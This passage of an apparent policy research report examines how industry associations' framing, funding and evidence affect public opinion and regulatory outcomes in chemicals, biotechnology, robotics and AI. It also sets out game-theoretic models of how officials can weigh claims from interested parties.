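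In *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026) tested messages about electric-car subsidies and carbon taxes on 9,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom. Some respondents saw a flyer with no named sender. Others learned that Greenpeace supported the policy. Some of this second group also learned about a protest, a supporting coalition of business groups, unions and other organisations, or both. The anonymous flyer increased support for the subsidy about as much as the messages from named groups. The coalition was no more persuasive than Greenpeace alone. Most messages had no clear effect on support for the tax, which would have cost respondents money.

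But respondents who heard that Greenpeace or its allies backed the subsidy estimated that public support for it was roughly 7 to 12 percentage points higher. An endorsement could therefore mislead people about how popular a policy is, even if it doesn't make the argument more convincing.

### Politicians as subjects

Politicians meet lobbyists regularly, so they might be better than voters at taking lobbyists' motives into account, but few experiments have tested this. In *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz obtained usable answers from about 300 Chilean politicians in 2022, from local councillors to members of Congress. They gave academics and a government agency an average trust score of 5.5 out of 7, and interest groups 4.3. The association of private banks scored lowest, at 3.6.

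The politicians then read about three fictionalised policies, each with benefits and drawbacks, and rated them from 1 to 10. Cruz varied only who pointed out the drawbacks.

| Policy | Source of the criticism | Trust in the source (out of 7) | Rating of the policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Housing density** | University academic | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| **Housing density** | Invented housing association | 5.2 | 5.4 |
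| **Nuclear energy** | Government agency | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| **Nuclear energy** | Oceana, an environmental group | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| **Bank regulation** | Bank workers' union | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| **Bank regulation** | Association of private banks | 3.6 | 6.2 |

None of the differences in the policy ratings was statistically significant. Cruz concludes that politicians trusted interest groups less but found them no less persuasive.

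That conclusion is too confident for such a small study. Politicians who discount criticism from a source they distrust should rate the policy higher when that source makes the criticism. The ratings for nuclear energy and bank regulation both differ in this direction, by about half a point. Cruz describes the bank result as the opposite of what trust would predict, which seems to be a mistake. With only about 150 politicians reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. But when Cruz combined all three policies, politicians who trusted the source more did not give lower ratings. The experiment had no version without the criticism, so it cannot show whether the criticism persuaded anyone.

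Other experiments have tested who gets to speak to politicians. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the American education campaign group 50CAN, reports that being a donor or a constituent helps people get meetings with elected officials. An association that gets more meetings may have more influence even if officials treat every argument they hear equally.

The main limit of all this research is that participants read one message in a survey, while an official may deal with the same lobbyist for years. The official can compare last year's forecast with what happened, and a lobbyist who loses the official's trust may not get another meeting. This gives lobbyists a reason to be accurate, at least about things officials can check. But years of friendly contact and useful help could also make an official less suspicious, and survey experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

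### Messages about AI

Most experiments on how people respond to messages about AI vary the message but not the speaker. The best evidence on warnings of AI catastrophe is still Hoes and Gilardi's study, which found that these warnings do not distract people from AI's present harms.

A less rigorous study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%. As in Dür's trade experiment, people who knew least about the subject changed their views most. But the study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

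Fewer studies have directly tested the rivalry frame. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early study by the research group GovAI, Americans read different arguments about an AI arms race. The researchers concluded that campaigners who warn about such a race need to explain the policy trade-offs. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which most American voters, asked to choose, preferred stricter AI rules to keeping the lead over China. Because the poll was not an experiment, it does not show how much mentioning China changed voters' answers.

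*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, suggests that people can accept the rivalry frame but reject the policy that usually comes with it. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States regulated its own companies, but most of them supported a binding international agreement rather than an end to regulation. The benefit frame did badly in the same tests because people did not believe many of the claims about rapid improvements in health. The tests measured how people reacted to scripts, which may not reflect how much their views changed.

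There is even less evidence on the cost frame. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people information about how technology would affect jobs. That information concerns a possible harm from AI itself, whereas trade associations usually warn about the cost of regulating it.

Researchers could learn more by varying the speaker as well as the message. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports how American voters rated quotations from prominent people with strong opinions about AI. The researchers removed the speakers' names to avoid bias. This is sensible for comparing messages, but showing the names to half the respondents would also have tested whether people discount what an AI executive says.

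### How long the effects last

Messages usually have less influence outside a survey. In *Can Interest Groups Persuade the Public?*, Mader, Jungherr and colleagues tested this with a German employers' group that supported TTIP. One group of people received the employers' information by post, another read it in a survey, and a third received nothing. Of the 7,826 people who began the experiment, 4,659 completed all three rounds of questions. People can ignore a letter more easily than a survey question, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the letter had a small effect and the survey version a larger one.

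Television advertisements have done little better. Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 31,404 American voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about immigration or transgender rights. Voters remembered the advertisements, but three of the four had minimal influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day of its last broadcast. In *Are citizens responsive to interest groups?*, Junk and Rasmussen describe a Danish field experiment with more than 5,000 people, in which a consumer group's campaign changed what people said they would do as consumers but not their attitudes.

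Studies of AI chatbots show a similar gap between forced and ordinary exposure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had had little effect on those views. Earlier studies had found chatbots very persuasive when instructed to change someone's mind, but they measured only the effect of persuasive conversations that took place. Outside a study, a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots sway people.

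It is less clear whether a counter-argument cancels the effect of a message. Each of Dür's respondents read only one argument about TTIP, so the results do not show what happens when people hear both sides. The argument against the deal had a much stronger effect than the argument for it, so the two might not have cancelled out. In real campaigns, the side with better arguments or more money may win. The American Marketing Association's *How Industries Use Direct-to-Public Persuasion in Policy Conflicts* (2022) describes American ballot campaigns in which industries often overcame early majority support for their opponents. The researchers credit persuasive arguments, but industries also had more resources, and frequent repetition may make a weaker argument more effective than a better one.

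### Hidden funding

Companies sometimes fund front groups, which appear independent. Dür argues that these groups do little to make an argument more persuasive to the public, though they may help get it into the media. This fits an earlier experiment by Nicholson, cited by Dür, in which support for an invented ballot proposal was the same whether its sponsor was the tobacco industry or a public health group.

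Few experiments have directly tested what happens when people discover a hidden funder. In a related experiment in Ireland with 569 participants, Crepaz found that information about lobbying did not improve people's trust in interest groups. The information might give people good reason for distrust, so this result isn't necessarily a failure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warning people before they talked to a chatbot that would try to change their minds helped protect them against persuasion. A warning about an association may work differently, however, because people may have little experience of being lobbied by a machine.

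Officials face a different problem if they use the number and variety of groups on each side as evidence. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, compared comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations from large companies' foundations. They found three patterns:

- A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year.
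- Its comments were closer in content to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were, especially just after a donation.
- When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment.

Bertrand and colleagues also compared the same pairs of companies and nonprofits at different times, so the first two results do not arise merely because some pairs always have similar interests. The third result is weaker evidence of influence, because a company that cares a lot about a rule may both fund allies and write a better comment, and an agency can discuss an argument at length without accepting it.

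The donations may have bought the comments. Bertrand and colleagues cite a children's dentistry association that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay but began to call the evidence "unclear" around the time it received $1 million from Coca-Cola's foundation. But a company may also donate to groups that already agree with it to help them afford to comment. The study cannot fully separate these explanations because the donations were not randomly assigned.

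Either way, an official who does not know about the money may overestimate the support for a claim. Suppose an official thinks a company's claim is equally likely to be true or false, and expects an independent nonprofit to judge such claims correctly three times out of four. If two nonprofits reach their judgements separately and both endorse the claim, the calculation is:

*odds that the claim is true = 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1*

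The official should then be 90% sure. If the company paid both nonprofits to agree regardless of what the evidence showed, their endorsements provide no evidence and the odds are still even.

Sincere comments can mislead too. Suppose ten nonprofits have studied the claim, only three agree with the company, and none can afford to write a comment. If the company funds those three, the official will read three honest endorsements and no objections.

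This is not rare in American rulemaking. On rules that the government classed as significant, agencies received about three comments from nonprofits with financial ties to a commenting company for every five comments from companies. About half of those ties involved a recent donation. The figures exclude direct corporate gifts, which are harder to trace than gifts made through a foundation. Most corporate charity probably has no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated.

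Companies seem to think the source of a message matters. In a leaked email about funding outside advocates for its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wanted to keep the company "in the background so as not to harm the credibility of the information". The experiments suggest that the executive may have overestimated how much the public would discount Monsanto's name. But the executive had good reason to hide the company's involvement from an official who was counting independent supporters.

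## Which framings preceded which regulatory outcomes

Survey experiments measure how people react to a message, but lobbyists want to pass or block laws. Researchers who have followed many proposals to their outcomes have found no frame that reliably succeeds. A frame seems to help when everyone on one side uses it, or when it ties a group's aim to the public interest. The outcome also depends on how much opposition the group faces, whether it is defending existing rules, and what the government already wanted.

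### What counts as winning

Most of these researchers measure preference attainment, the match between what a group asked for and what it got. The score depends on where they start measuring. In simplified form:

*preference attainment = distance from the request to the starting point − distance from the request to the outcome*

Suppose researchers rate the strictness of exhaust limits from 0 to 100. The current law is at 20, and the European Commission proposes 80. Carmakers want to keep it at 20, an environmental group wants 90, and the final law is at 60.

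| Starting point | Carmakers | Environmental group |
|---|---|---|
| **Current law (20)** | 0 − 40 = −40 | 70 − 30 = +40 |
| **Commission's proposal (80)** | 60 − 40 = +20 | 10 − 30 = −20 |

The carmakers lost if researchers measure the outcome against the current law, but won if they measure it against the proposal. Both baselines are valid, but a claim that business usually wins or loses may depend on which one researchers use.

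A high score does not prove that the group caused the outcome, and a group with a low score can still have influenced it. If the exhaust limit would have been 80 without the carmakers' lobbying, they achieved a lot even though they score −40 against the current law.

Researchers can instead ask lobbyists how much influence they had, or ask other people which groups matter. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared these two measures with preference attainment for 312 participants in Swiss energy policy. The three measures differed substantially on who had influence. Groups with more money for politics scored higher on some measures and lower on others.

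### Frames across many issues

Junk and Rasmussen tested the effect of frames most directly. They used newspaper articles on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom to record which concerns, such as safety, the economy, the environment or rights, were stressed by more than 600 business groups, campaign groups, unions and others. They then checked whether each group got the policy it wanted.

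A group's success depended on how its whole camp (all the lobbyists on the same side of the issue) argued, while its own choice of frame made no significant difference. A member's predicted chance of success was 26% in the camps with the most mixed messages and 65% in the most united camps. A group also did better when its camp's main frame came to dominate the debate (63%) than when a different frame did (41%).

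Causation could run the other way, since journalists may repeat the arguments of the side that is already winning, and a camp may find it easier to agree on a message when its case is strong. If the effect is real, though, a trade association is useful to its members partly because it gets them to say the same thing. It has less control over allies outside the industry, who belong to the camp too.

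Lobbyists rarely change what a debate is about once it is under way. In *Washington*, Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) asked lobbyists from a random sample of organisations which federal issue they had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the sale of bear organs. They interviewed 315 people, then went back to one person on each issue 18 to 24 months later. The terms of the debate had changed on only four of the 98 issues.

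The only complete change in framing concerned a telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. Phone companies wanted Congress to abolish it, but a recession shifted the discussion to the $5 billion a year that the government would lose, and the proposal died. Shops had more success in a dispute over taxing internet sales, where they added the argument that online sellers should not have an unfair advantage. Berry and colleagues counted this as a partial change.

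They give several reasons why reframing is rare:

- Opponents watch each other closely and answer any new argument.
- Groups have already spent money on staff and research to support the old one.
- Allies have to agree before a coalition changes its message.

Most of the 98 issues were already well advanced, so the results do not show whether the first frame to take hold matters. Two years is also a short follow-up period. The American Chemistry Council defended the 1976 chemicals act for about three decades before it asked for reform, and a follow-up at almost any point in those years would have found a stable frame. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007) distinguish one lobbyist's framing from the way a whole debate comes to focus on one aspect of an issue. They doubt that individual lobbyists can focus a whole debate in this way, because politics would have little structure if they could.

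*Blessing or curse for advocacy?* (De Bruycker, 2019) examines 125 EU proposals from 2008 to 2010, using more than 200 interviews and 3,557 statements in the media. De Bruycker checked whether groups in the news linked their aims to the interests of citizens, consumers or the European public. Appearing in the news did not help by itself, but the roughly 19% of groups that successfully made this public-interest appeal were more likely to get what they wanted. Corporate lobby groups benefited as well as campaigners. The gain went mainly to groups that had sought publicity, for example through press conferences or advertising, rather than to those that journalists had quoted without their seeking it.

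De Bruycker measured success by asking both lobbyists and Commission spokespeople, and the two measures gave the same result. The finding is therefore unlikely to come only from lobbyists exaggerating their own success. But a group with a popular cause can make a public-interest appeal more convincingly, so some of the benefit may come from the cause itself. De Bruycker also warns that lobbyists may falsely claim to speak for the public.

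His result seems to conflict with Junk and Rasmussen's finding that individual frames have no effect. However, they recorded which topic a group stressed, while he recorded whose interests it claimed to serve. A carmaker that talks about affordable cars and an environmental group that talks about clean air stress different topics, but both can be appealing to the public interest.

### Business in Brussels and Washington

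Business loses more often in EU lawmaking than its resources might suggest. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) recorded the positions of 1,043 organisations and companies on 112 disputed issues in 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010. The final laws tended to move policy towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business wanted.

Their explanation rests on the position business starts from and has little to do with persuasion. Most Commission proposals regulate markets, most businesses prefer the existing rules, and most proposals eventually become law, so business starts on the defensive and at best limits its losses. Business did better when an issue caused little conflict between interest groups or when the European Parliament had a limited role.

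Dür and colleagues measured losses against the existing law, as in the first row of the exhaust example, so business could win large concessions on a proposal and still count as a loser. Their sample also leaves out rules that the Commission never proposed, perhaps because an industry had talked it out of them. Earlier researchers had found that the type of group made no difference to success in the EU, and De Bruycker found the same for the years that Dür and colleagues studied, so the question is still open.

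In Washington, defending existing policy is an advantage. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues for about four years, and little happened on most of them. Whether a group wanted to keep the policy already in place was one of the best single predictors of its success, and a better predictor than money. About 40% of the active advocates were government officials, so lobbyists often joined a side that already had support inside the government.

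According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), when historians attribute a significant policy change to interest groups, they often name groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations are much more numerous. But historians usually write about changes, so they may overlook an association that succeeds in keeping a law as it is for twenty years.

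Business seems to do better when agencies write detailed rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

The White House budget office reviews many rules before agencies issue them, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This fits the EU finding that business does better when nobody opposes it, although business may also choose to lobby on rules it expects to change.

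Unlikely allies may also help. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially likely to change a rule for a coalition of different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues people raised about economically important rules. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. An association could therefore lose on everything its members cared about and still report that an agency accepted many of its comments.

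Tran and colleagues report that Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they do this to protect themselves in court. An association's cost forecast may therefore appear in the official explanation of a rule without having affected the rule. But some commenters support a proposal as it stands and get what they want when the agency changes nothing.

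Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used language models to match comments to 12,243 individual requirements, such as deadlines or reporting duties, proposed in 29 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. Comments addressed only 5.6% of the requirements. Those that at least five people had addressed changed 69% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But within a single rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance, so controversial rules may simply change more. Most changes affected requirements that nobody had addressed.

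Requirements that somebody opposed changed about as often (62%) as those that somebody supported (68%). Fan and Yao take this as evidence that agencies don't simply follow the balance of opinion. Their conclusion goes a little too far, because they counted any change, whether it made the requirement stricter or weaker. An agency could have softened every requirement that companies opposed and tightened every one that campaigners supported, and the two rates would still look alike.

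Agencies rewrite much of what they propose. In Fan and Yao's sample, fewer than half of the proposed requirements reached the final rule word for word or nearly so. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reports even more turnover, probably in part because Leahey's method can count a reworded requirement as dropped. An association that asks for several changes will therefore often see some of them made, whether or not it influenced the agency.

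### The four industries compared

The next table applies the same questions to episodes from chemicals, biotechnology, robotics and AI. Associations usually combined several frames, so the table lists the one they relied on most. Robotics has one row because governments have proposed few rules specifically for robots, and robotics associations have mostly asked for support.

| Episode | Leading frame | Outcome for the industry | Was the claim accurate? | Strongest rival explanation |
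|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vinyl chloride limit, 1974** | Cost | Lost, after a three-month delay | No; companies complied within 18 months | Workers' deaths |
| **US chemicals act, until 2009** | Existing law | Won; no major reform | Doubtful; the EPA could not even ban most asbestos | Congress rarely reopens old laws |
| **US chemicals reform, 2016** | Uniformity | Mostly won, but with a stronger EPA | Yes; state rules did differ | The public had lost confidence in the old act |
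| **US biotechnology framework, 1986** | Existing law | Won | Largely, on the safety of crops | The White House already disliked new regulation |
| **Engineered crops in the EU, 1996–2015** | Benefit | Mostly lost | Yes on safety; mixed on benefits | The mad cow scandal |
| **US food labels, 2016** | Uniformity | Split; no state labelling laws, but compulsory disclosure | Doubtful on the cost of state labels | Large food companies broke ranks |
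| **Gene-edited plants in the EU, 2026** | Benefit | Partly won | Too early to tell | The new methods need not add foreign DNA |
| **Robot tax in the European Parliament, 2017** | Benefit | Won | Mixed; robots cost jobs in some places | Employment was growing |
| **California's SB 1047, 2024** | Cost | Won, by veto | Never tested | The governor thought the bill covered the wrong models |
| **US Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025** | Uniformity | Lost, 99 to 1 | Partly; many laws, but little proof of conflict | A compromise between two Republicans collapsed |
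| **Connecticut's SB 5, 2026** | Uniformity | Lost | Too early to tell | The legislature had tried twice before |
| **US policy on testing frontier AI, 2026** | Self-regulation | Won; reviews are voluntary | Too early to tell | The administration already preferred voluntary measures |
| **EU duties on general-purpose AI, 2023** | Existing law | Mostly lost | Disputed | The release of ChatGPT |
| **Delay of the EU's AI Act, 2026** | Cost | Mostly won | Yes, about the missing standards | Several governments wanted a delay too |

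Every frame that appears more than once succeeded at least partly in one episode and failed in another. The closest comparison is the benefit frame, because European biotechnology companies told the same institutions for decades that their plants would be good for Europe. They mostly lost on engineered crops and partly won on gene-edited ones, but by then both the technique and the promised benefits had changed.

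The uniformity frame worked better when Congress offered something in exchange for overriding the states. In 2016 the chemical industry accepted a stronger federal regulator, and the food industry had to accept mandatory disclosure. In 2025 the Senate voted on a ban on state AI laws that would have put almost nothing in their place. The three votes suggest that the terms of the deal mattered more than the argument for a single rule, which was much the same each time. The FRONTIER Act is an exception so far, because it offered federal duties but did not get out of committee.

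The accuracy of the industry's claims did not predict regulatory outcomes either. Its main claim held up reasonably well in four episodes: the 2016 chemicals reform, the 1986 framework, engineered crops in the EU and the delay of the AI Act. The industry got all or most of what it wanted in three of these but mostly lost on the crops. Among the episodes where its main claim held up badly, it lost on vinyl chloride but successfully defended the old chemicals act for three decades.

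### Patterns and their exceptions

When states begin to act, industries seem to ask for a single national rule, and they sometimes accept a strict one to get it. The chemical industry is the clearest example, because its association called for reform in 2009 after several states had restricted chemicals. Food labelling and AI fit the pattern only partly. The food associations asked Congress for a voluntary national system and got a compulsory one. ITI and TechNet welcomed the June 2026 draft of a federal AI law, but NetChoice objected to its audits. Cambridge's restrictions on recombinant DNA research also led to calls for a national law, but most of those calls came from universities. The biotechnology association's support for the 1986 framework is an exception, because companies wanted federal rules mainly to end confusion among federal agencies.

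The evidence that the cost frame fails after visible deaths is weaker, because only vinyl chloride clearly fits. Robots have killed workers too, and OSHA still has no rule specifically for them, although those deaths came one at a time and never produced a crisis like the one in Louisville. The cost frame also failed without visible deaths in 1990, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act despite the Business Roundtable's forecast of heavy job losses. Deaths may well still make a cost argument harder to win.

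Junk and Rasmussen's results suggest that a united industry should do better than a divided one. This fits two episodes in which the industry was divided. Food companies began labelling their products nationwide while their associations were still fighting compulsory labels, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws. But the vinyl chloride industry was largely united in public and lost, and SB 1047's opponents won even though Anthropic had told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

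Sympathetic governments explain more of the trade associations' victories than framing does. The Reagan White House disliked new regulation before the biotechnology industry endorsed its framework. The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures on AI before trade associations asked for them. France and Germany called for a delay to the AI Act the day before the Commission proposed one. The main exception is the Senate's 99–1 vote to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, which passed even though Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the president wanted to override those laws.

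The EU delay was also part of a wider effort to simplify European law through packages of amendments known as omnibuses. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) notes that critics have accused this effort of leading to deregulation. It also reports that interest organisations made up most of the audience at the targeted online meetings that replaced slower consultation. The simplification effort is therefore a rival explanation for the delay, but it may also have given the associations easier access to policymakers.

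All these patterns rest on the assumption that the frame came first and the outcome followed. Lobbyists may instead choose a frame because of the outcome they expect. *Public contestation over agricultural pollution* hypothesizes that a coalition expecting to lose will use arguments that draw more people into the dispute, while one expecting to win will try to contain it. The chemical industry's move to the uniformity frame could be an example if the industry had concluded that it would lose in the states anyway.

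### Why the cases cannot support a forecast

Fourteen episodes are too few to separate the possible causes. For example, an episode may or may not involve visible deaths, a united industry, a sympathetic government, state laws already in force, and an industry defending existing rules. These five conditions can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. Where two conditions occurred together, the table does not show which one mattered.

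With so few cases, chance will also produce patterns that look perfect. If an outcome is as random as a coin toss, a supposed rule about it will still hold in three cases out of three one time in eight. Someone who tries five unrelated rules, each on three cases, has the following chance of finding at least one that never fails:

*1 − (7/8)⁵ = about 49%*

An analyst who already knows the result can nearly always find a reason for it, and can choose which of several frames to call the leading one. For example, an analyst who classifies the argument about missing standards as a cost frame would credit cost framing with two successes, while one who treats it as a separate argument about feasibility would credit cost framing with only one.

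The episodes are also not independent. Many of the same companies and associations worked on SB 1047, the Senate ban and the FRONTIER Act, and each side learned from the previous fight. Counting them as three separate tests overstates the evidence.

The choice of cases also distorts the results. Baumgartner and colleagues found in their random sample that defending existing policy was an advantage, and Baumgartner puts the share of lobbying campaigns that failed to change policy at 60%. In the table, however, asking for change appears to work at least as well as resisting it. The industry won four of the seven episodes in which it was mainly defending existing rules, and it got at least part of what it wanted in four of the five in which it was mainly asking for a change. The most likely reason for the difference is that people write about disputes in which something happened. An association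 that asks for a new law and gets no response leaves little to study, and so does one that quietly prevents a proposal from ever appearing.

A forecaster would do better to start from that 60% and adjust it cautiously for each case. To test whether frames improve the forecast, researchers would need a very large random sample of proposals, including minor ones and ones that stall, and would have to record each side's arguments before the outcome is known. Berry and colleagues did most of this for 98 issues and found only four that had been even partly reframed, too few to learn what makes reframing succeed.

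## How officials can weigh evidence from interested bodies

An official deciding on a rule needs to know which claims are true. Those best placed to know are often companies that would gain if the official believed something false. Economists have modeled this problem since the early 1980s, and their answers depend mostly on whether the official can check what an association says and whether an informed opponent is there to reply.

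### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it.

Suppose that a rule's true burden on an industry lies somewhere between 0 (trivial) and 1 (ruinous), and that every value is equally likely. The industry's association knows the burden and the official does not. The official wants to grant relief, such as extra time or exemptions, that matches the burden. The association wants 0.1 more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the relief it wanted and the relief the official grants:

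*official's loss = (relief − burden)²*

*association's loss = (relief − burden − 0.1)²*

Officials cannot rely on exact figures from an association that gains by overstating its members' burden. If an official believed the figures, an association whose members faced a burden of 0.4 would report 0.5 and get exactly what it wanted. If the official expected this and subtracted 0.1, the association would add more to compensate, and the official would eventually learn nothing from the figures.

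A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the association reports only whether the burden is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The official grants 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high", the middle of each range. If the true burden is 0.29, the association would like 0.39, which is 0.24 away from 0.15 and 0.26 away from 0.65, so it does better by honestly reporting "low". If the true burden is 0.31, it would like 0.41, which is closer to 0.65, so it does better by honestly reporting "high".

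In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the general rule for a sender biased in the opposite direction. With the bias in the direction assumed here, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.1, the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 wide, and a third does not fit. At 0.25 or more, even two do not fit, because the association would say "high" whatever the truth was.

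| Association's bias | Most messages possible | Where the ranges split | Official's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| **0.1** | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| **0.2** | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| **0.25 or more** | 1 | No split | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, a report of "low" narrows the burden to less than a third of the scale, while a report of "high" narrows it only to 70%. An association that wants relief therefore gives the official more information when it admits that a rule is bearable than when it complains.

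The association also loses from its own unreliability. At a bias of 0.1 its average loss is 0.041, but this would fall to 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact burden and the official knew it had. An association with a good case therefore has a selfish reason to welcome checks on what it says. Officials also do worse if they ignore associations. Dean points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver doesn't listen, but at this bias it would raise the official's average loss from 0.031 to 0.083.

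Crawford and Sobel assume that the official knows the direction and size of the bias, that the two sides communicate only once, and that lying carries no penalty. Lying to a US agency can carry one, because a knowingly false statement of fact can be a crime, although a forecast that merely turns out wrong is not. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines senders who can lie but are penalized for it. They nearly always exaggerate, and those whose true situation is near the top of the scale all make the most extreme claims. An industry that says "this rule will destroy us" could therefore be facing destruction or just a few bad years.

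### Facts that someone can check

Other facts come with proof, such as invoices, which a company can show to an official or withhold but cannot easily forge. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advice of this kind and found that a sceptical listener may be able to learn the whole truth from a single biased source.

Suppose that a filter costs each company between $1 million and $10 million, and that every company wants the official to think it expensive. A company that paid $10 million will produce the invoice. The official then knows that any company that keeps quiet paid $9 million or less, so a company that paid $9 million will produce its invoice too, to avoid being taken for one that paid less. The same reasoning applies to a company that paid $8 million, and so on down to $2 million. Only a company that paid $1 million has nothing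 to gain by producing its invoice, so the official can infer that a company that keeps quiet paid $1 million.

An official can draw conclusions from a company's failure to produce invoices only if the official knows that the invoices exist and which outcome the company wants. In early 1973 NIOSH did not know about the European tests of vinyl chloride on rats, so it could not infer anything from the chemical association's silence about them. Scepticism can also be unfair to a small firm that never kept good records, because the firm will look as though it is hiding something.

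Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties can make up for an official knowing less or being less suspicious, but hearing from more people isn't enough, because their interests must be sufficiently opposed.

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan reached a similar result for claims that nobody can check. In their model, a decision maker consults two experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, the second adds nothing. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other may bring out the full truth. By this reasoning, an official may learn no more from five technology associations' letters than from one, but might learn a good deal from a single letter from a union.

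Krishna and Morgan assume, however, that both experts know the same facts, while real associations often know different ones. A hospital association and a software association might both oppose an AI rule, each for reasons the other has never thought of. Five letters are therefore worth reading for their facts, even though the number of letters is poor evidence.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave another reason for wanting opponents in their 1999 article *Advocates*. They assumed that nobody can observe how hard an investigator searches for evidence, and that the investigator's reward depends only on the decision. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged, and so gains nothing from the second half of the search. Two opposing advocates would each gain by searching hard for evidence for their own side. This assumes that both can afford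 to search, which is often untrue when an industry faces a handful of volunteers.

### What a prediction of ruin is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a biased claim should move an official. Suppose that the official sees a 10% chance that a proposed rule would ruin an industry. The industry's association would predict ruin with probability 0.95 if the rule were ruinous, and with probability 0.80 if it were not. (All these numbers are invented.) After the association predicts ruin:

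*chance of ruin = (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.095 ÷ 0.815 ≈ 12%*

The prediction hardly matters, because the association would probably have made it anyway.

Now suppose instead that someone asks the association's witness at a hearing whether members can comply, and the witness says yes. The chance of hearing that is 0.02 if the rule is ruinous and 0.50 if it isn't. Starting again from 10%:

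*chance of ruin = (0.10 × 0.02) ÷ (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.002 ÷ 0.452 ≈ 0.4%*

An association can propose limits and warn of liquidation in the same dispute, as the chemical makers did over vinyl chloride. An official should have paid far more attention to the proposed limits than to the warning.

An association's silence about ruin is also evidence. The chance that it never mentions ruin is 5% if the rule is ruinous and 20% if it isn't, so silence lowers the probability that the rule is ruinous from 10% to less than 3%.

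Officials rarely know such probabilities, and researchers have checked too few industry forecasts to supply them. But an official can at least ask how likely the association would have been to say the same thing if it were false. In the example, if better procedures led the association to predict ruin in only 20% of the cases where the rule was harmless, its prediction would raise an official's estimate of the chance of ruin from 10% to about 35%, which would be a good reason to listen.

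### Disclosure and lobbying registers

All of these models depend on the official knowing which way a source leans, which disclosure of funding and membership reveals. Disclosure also shows when two endorsements are not independent, as when a company has paid a nonprofit that comments on the same rule. An association that lobbies Congress must name any organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in directing it. People who comment on a proposed rule have no general duty to disclose their funders.

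There is less evidence that disclosure improves judgement. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Officials who deal with lobbyists every week may be harder to mislead than laboratory volunteers, but the result suggests that disclosure alone may not protect them from biased advice.

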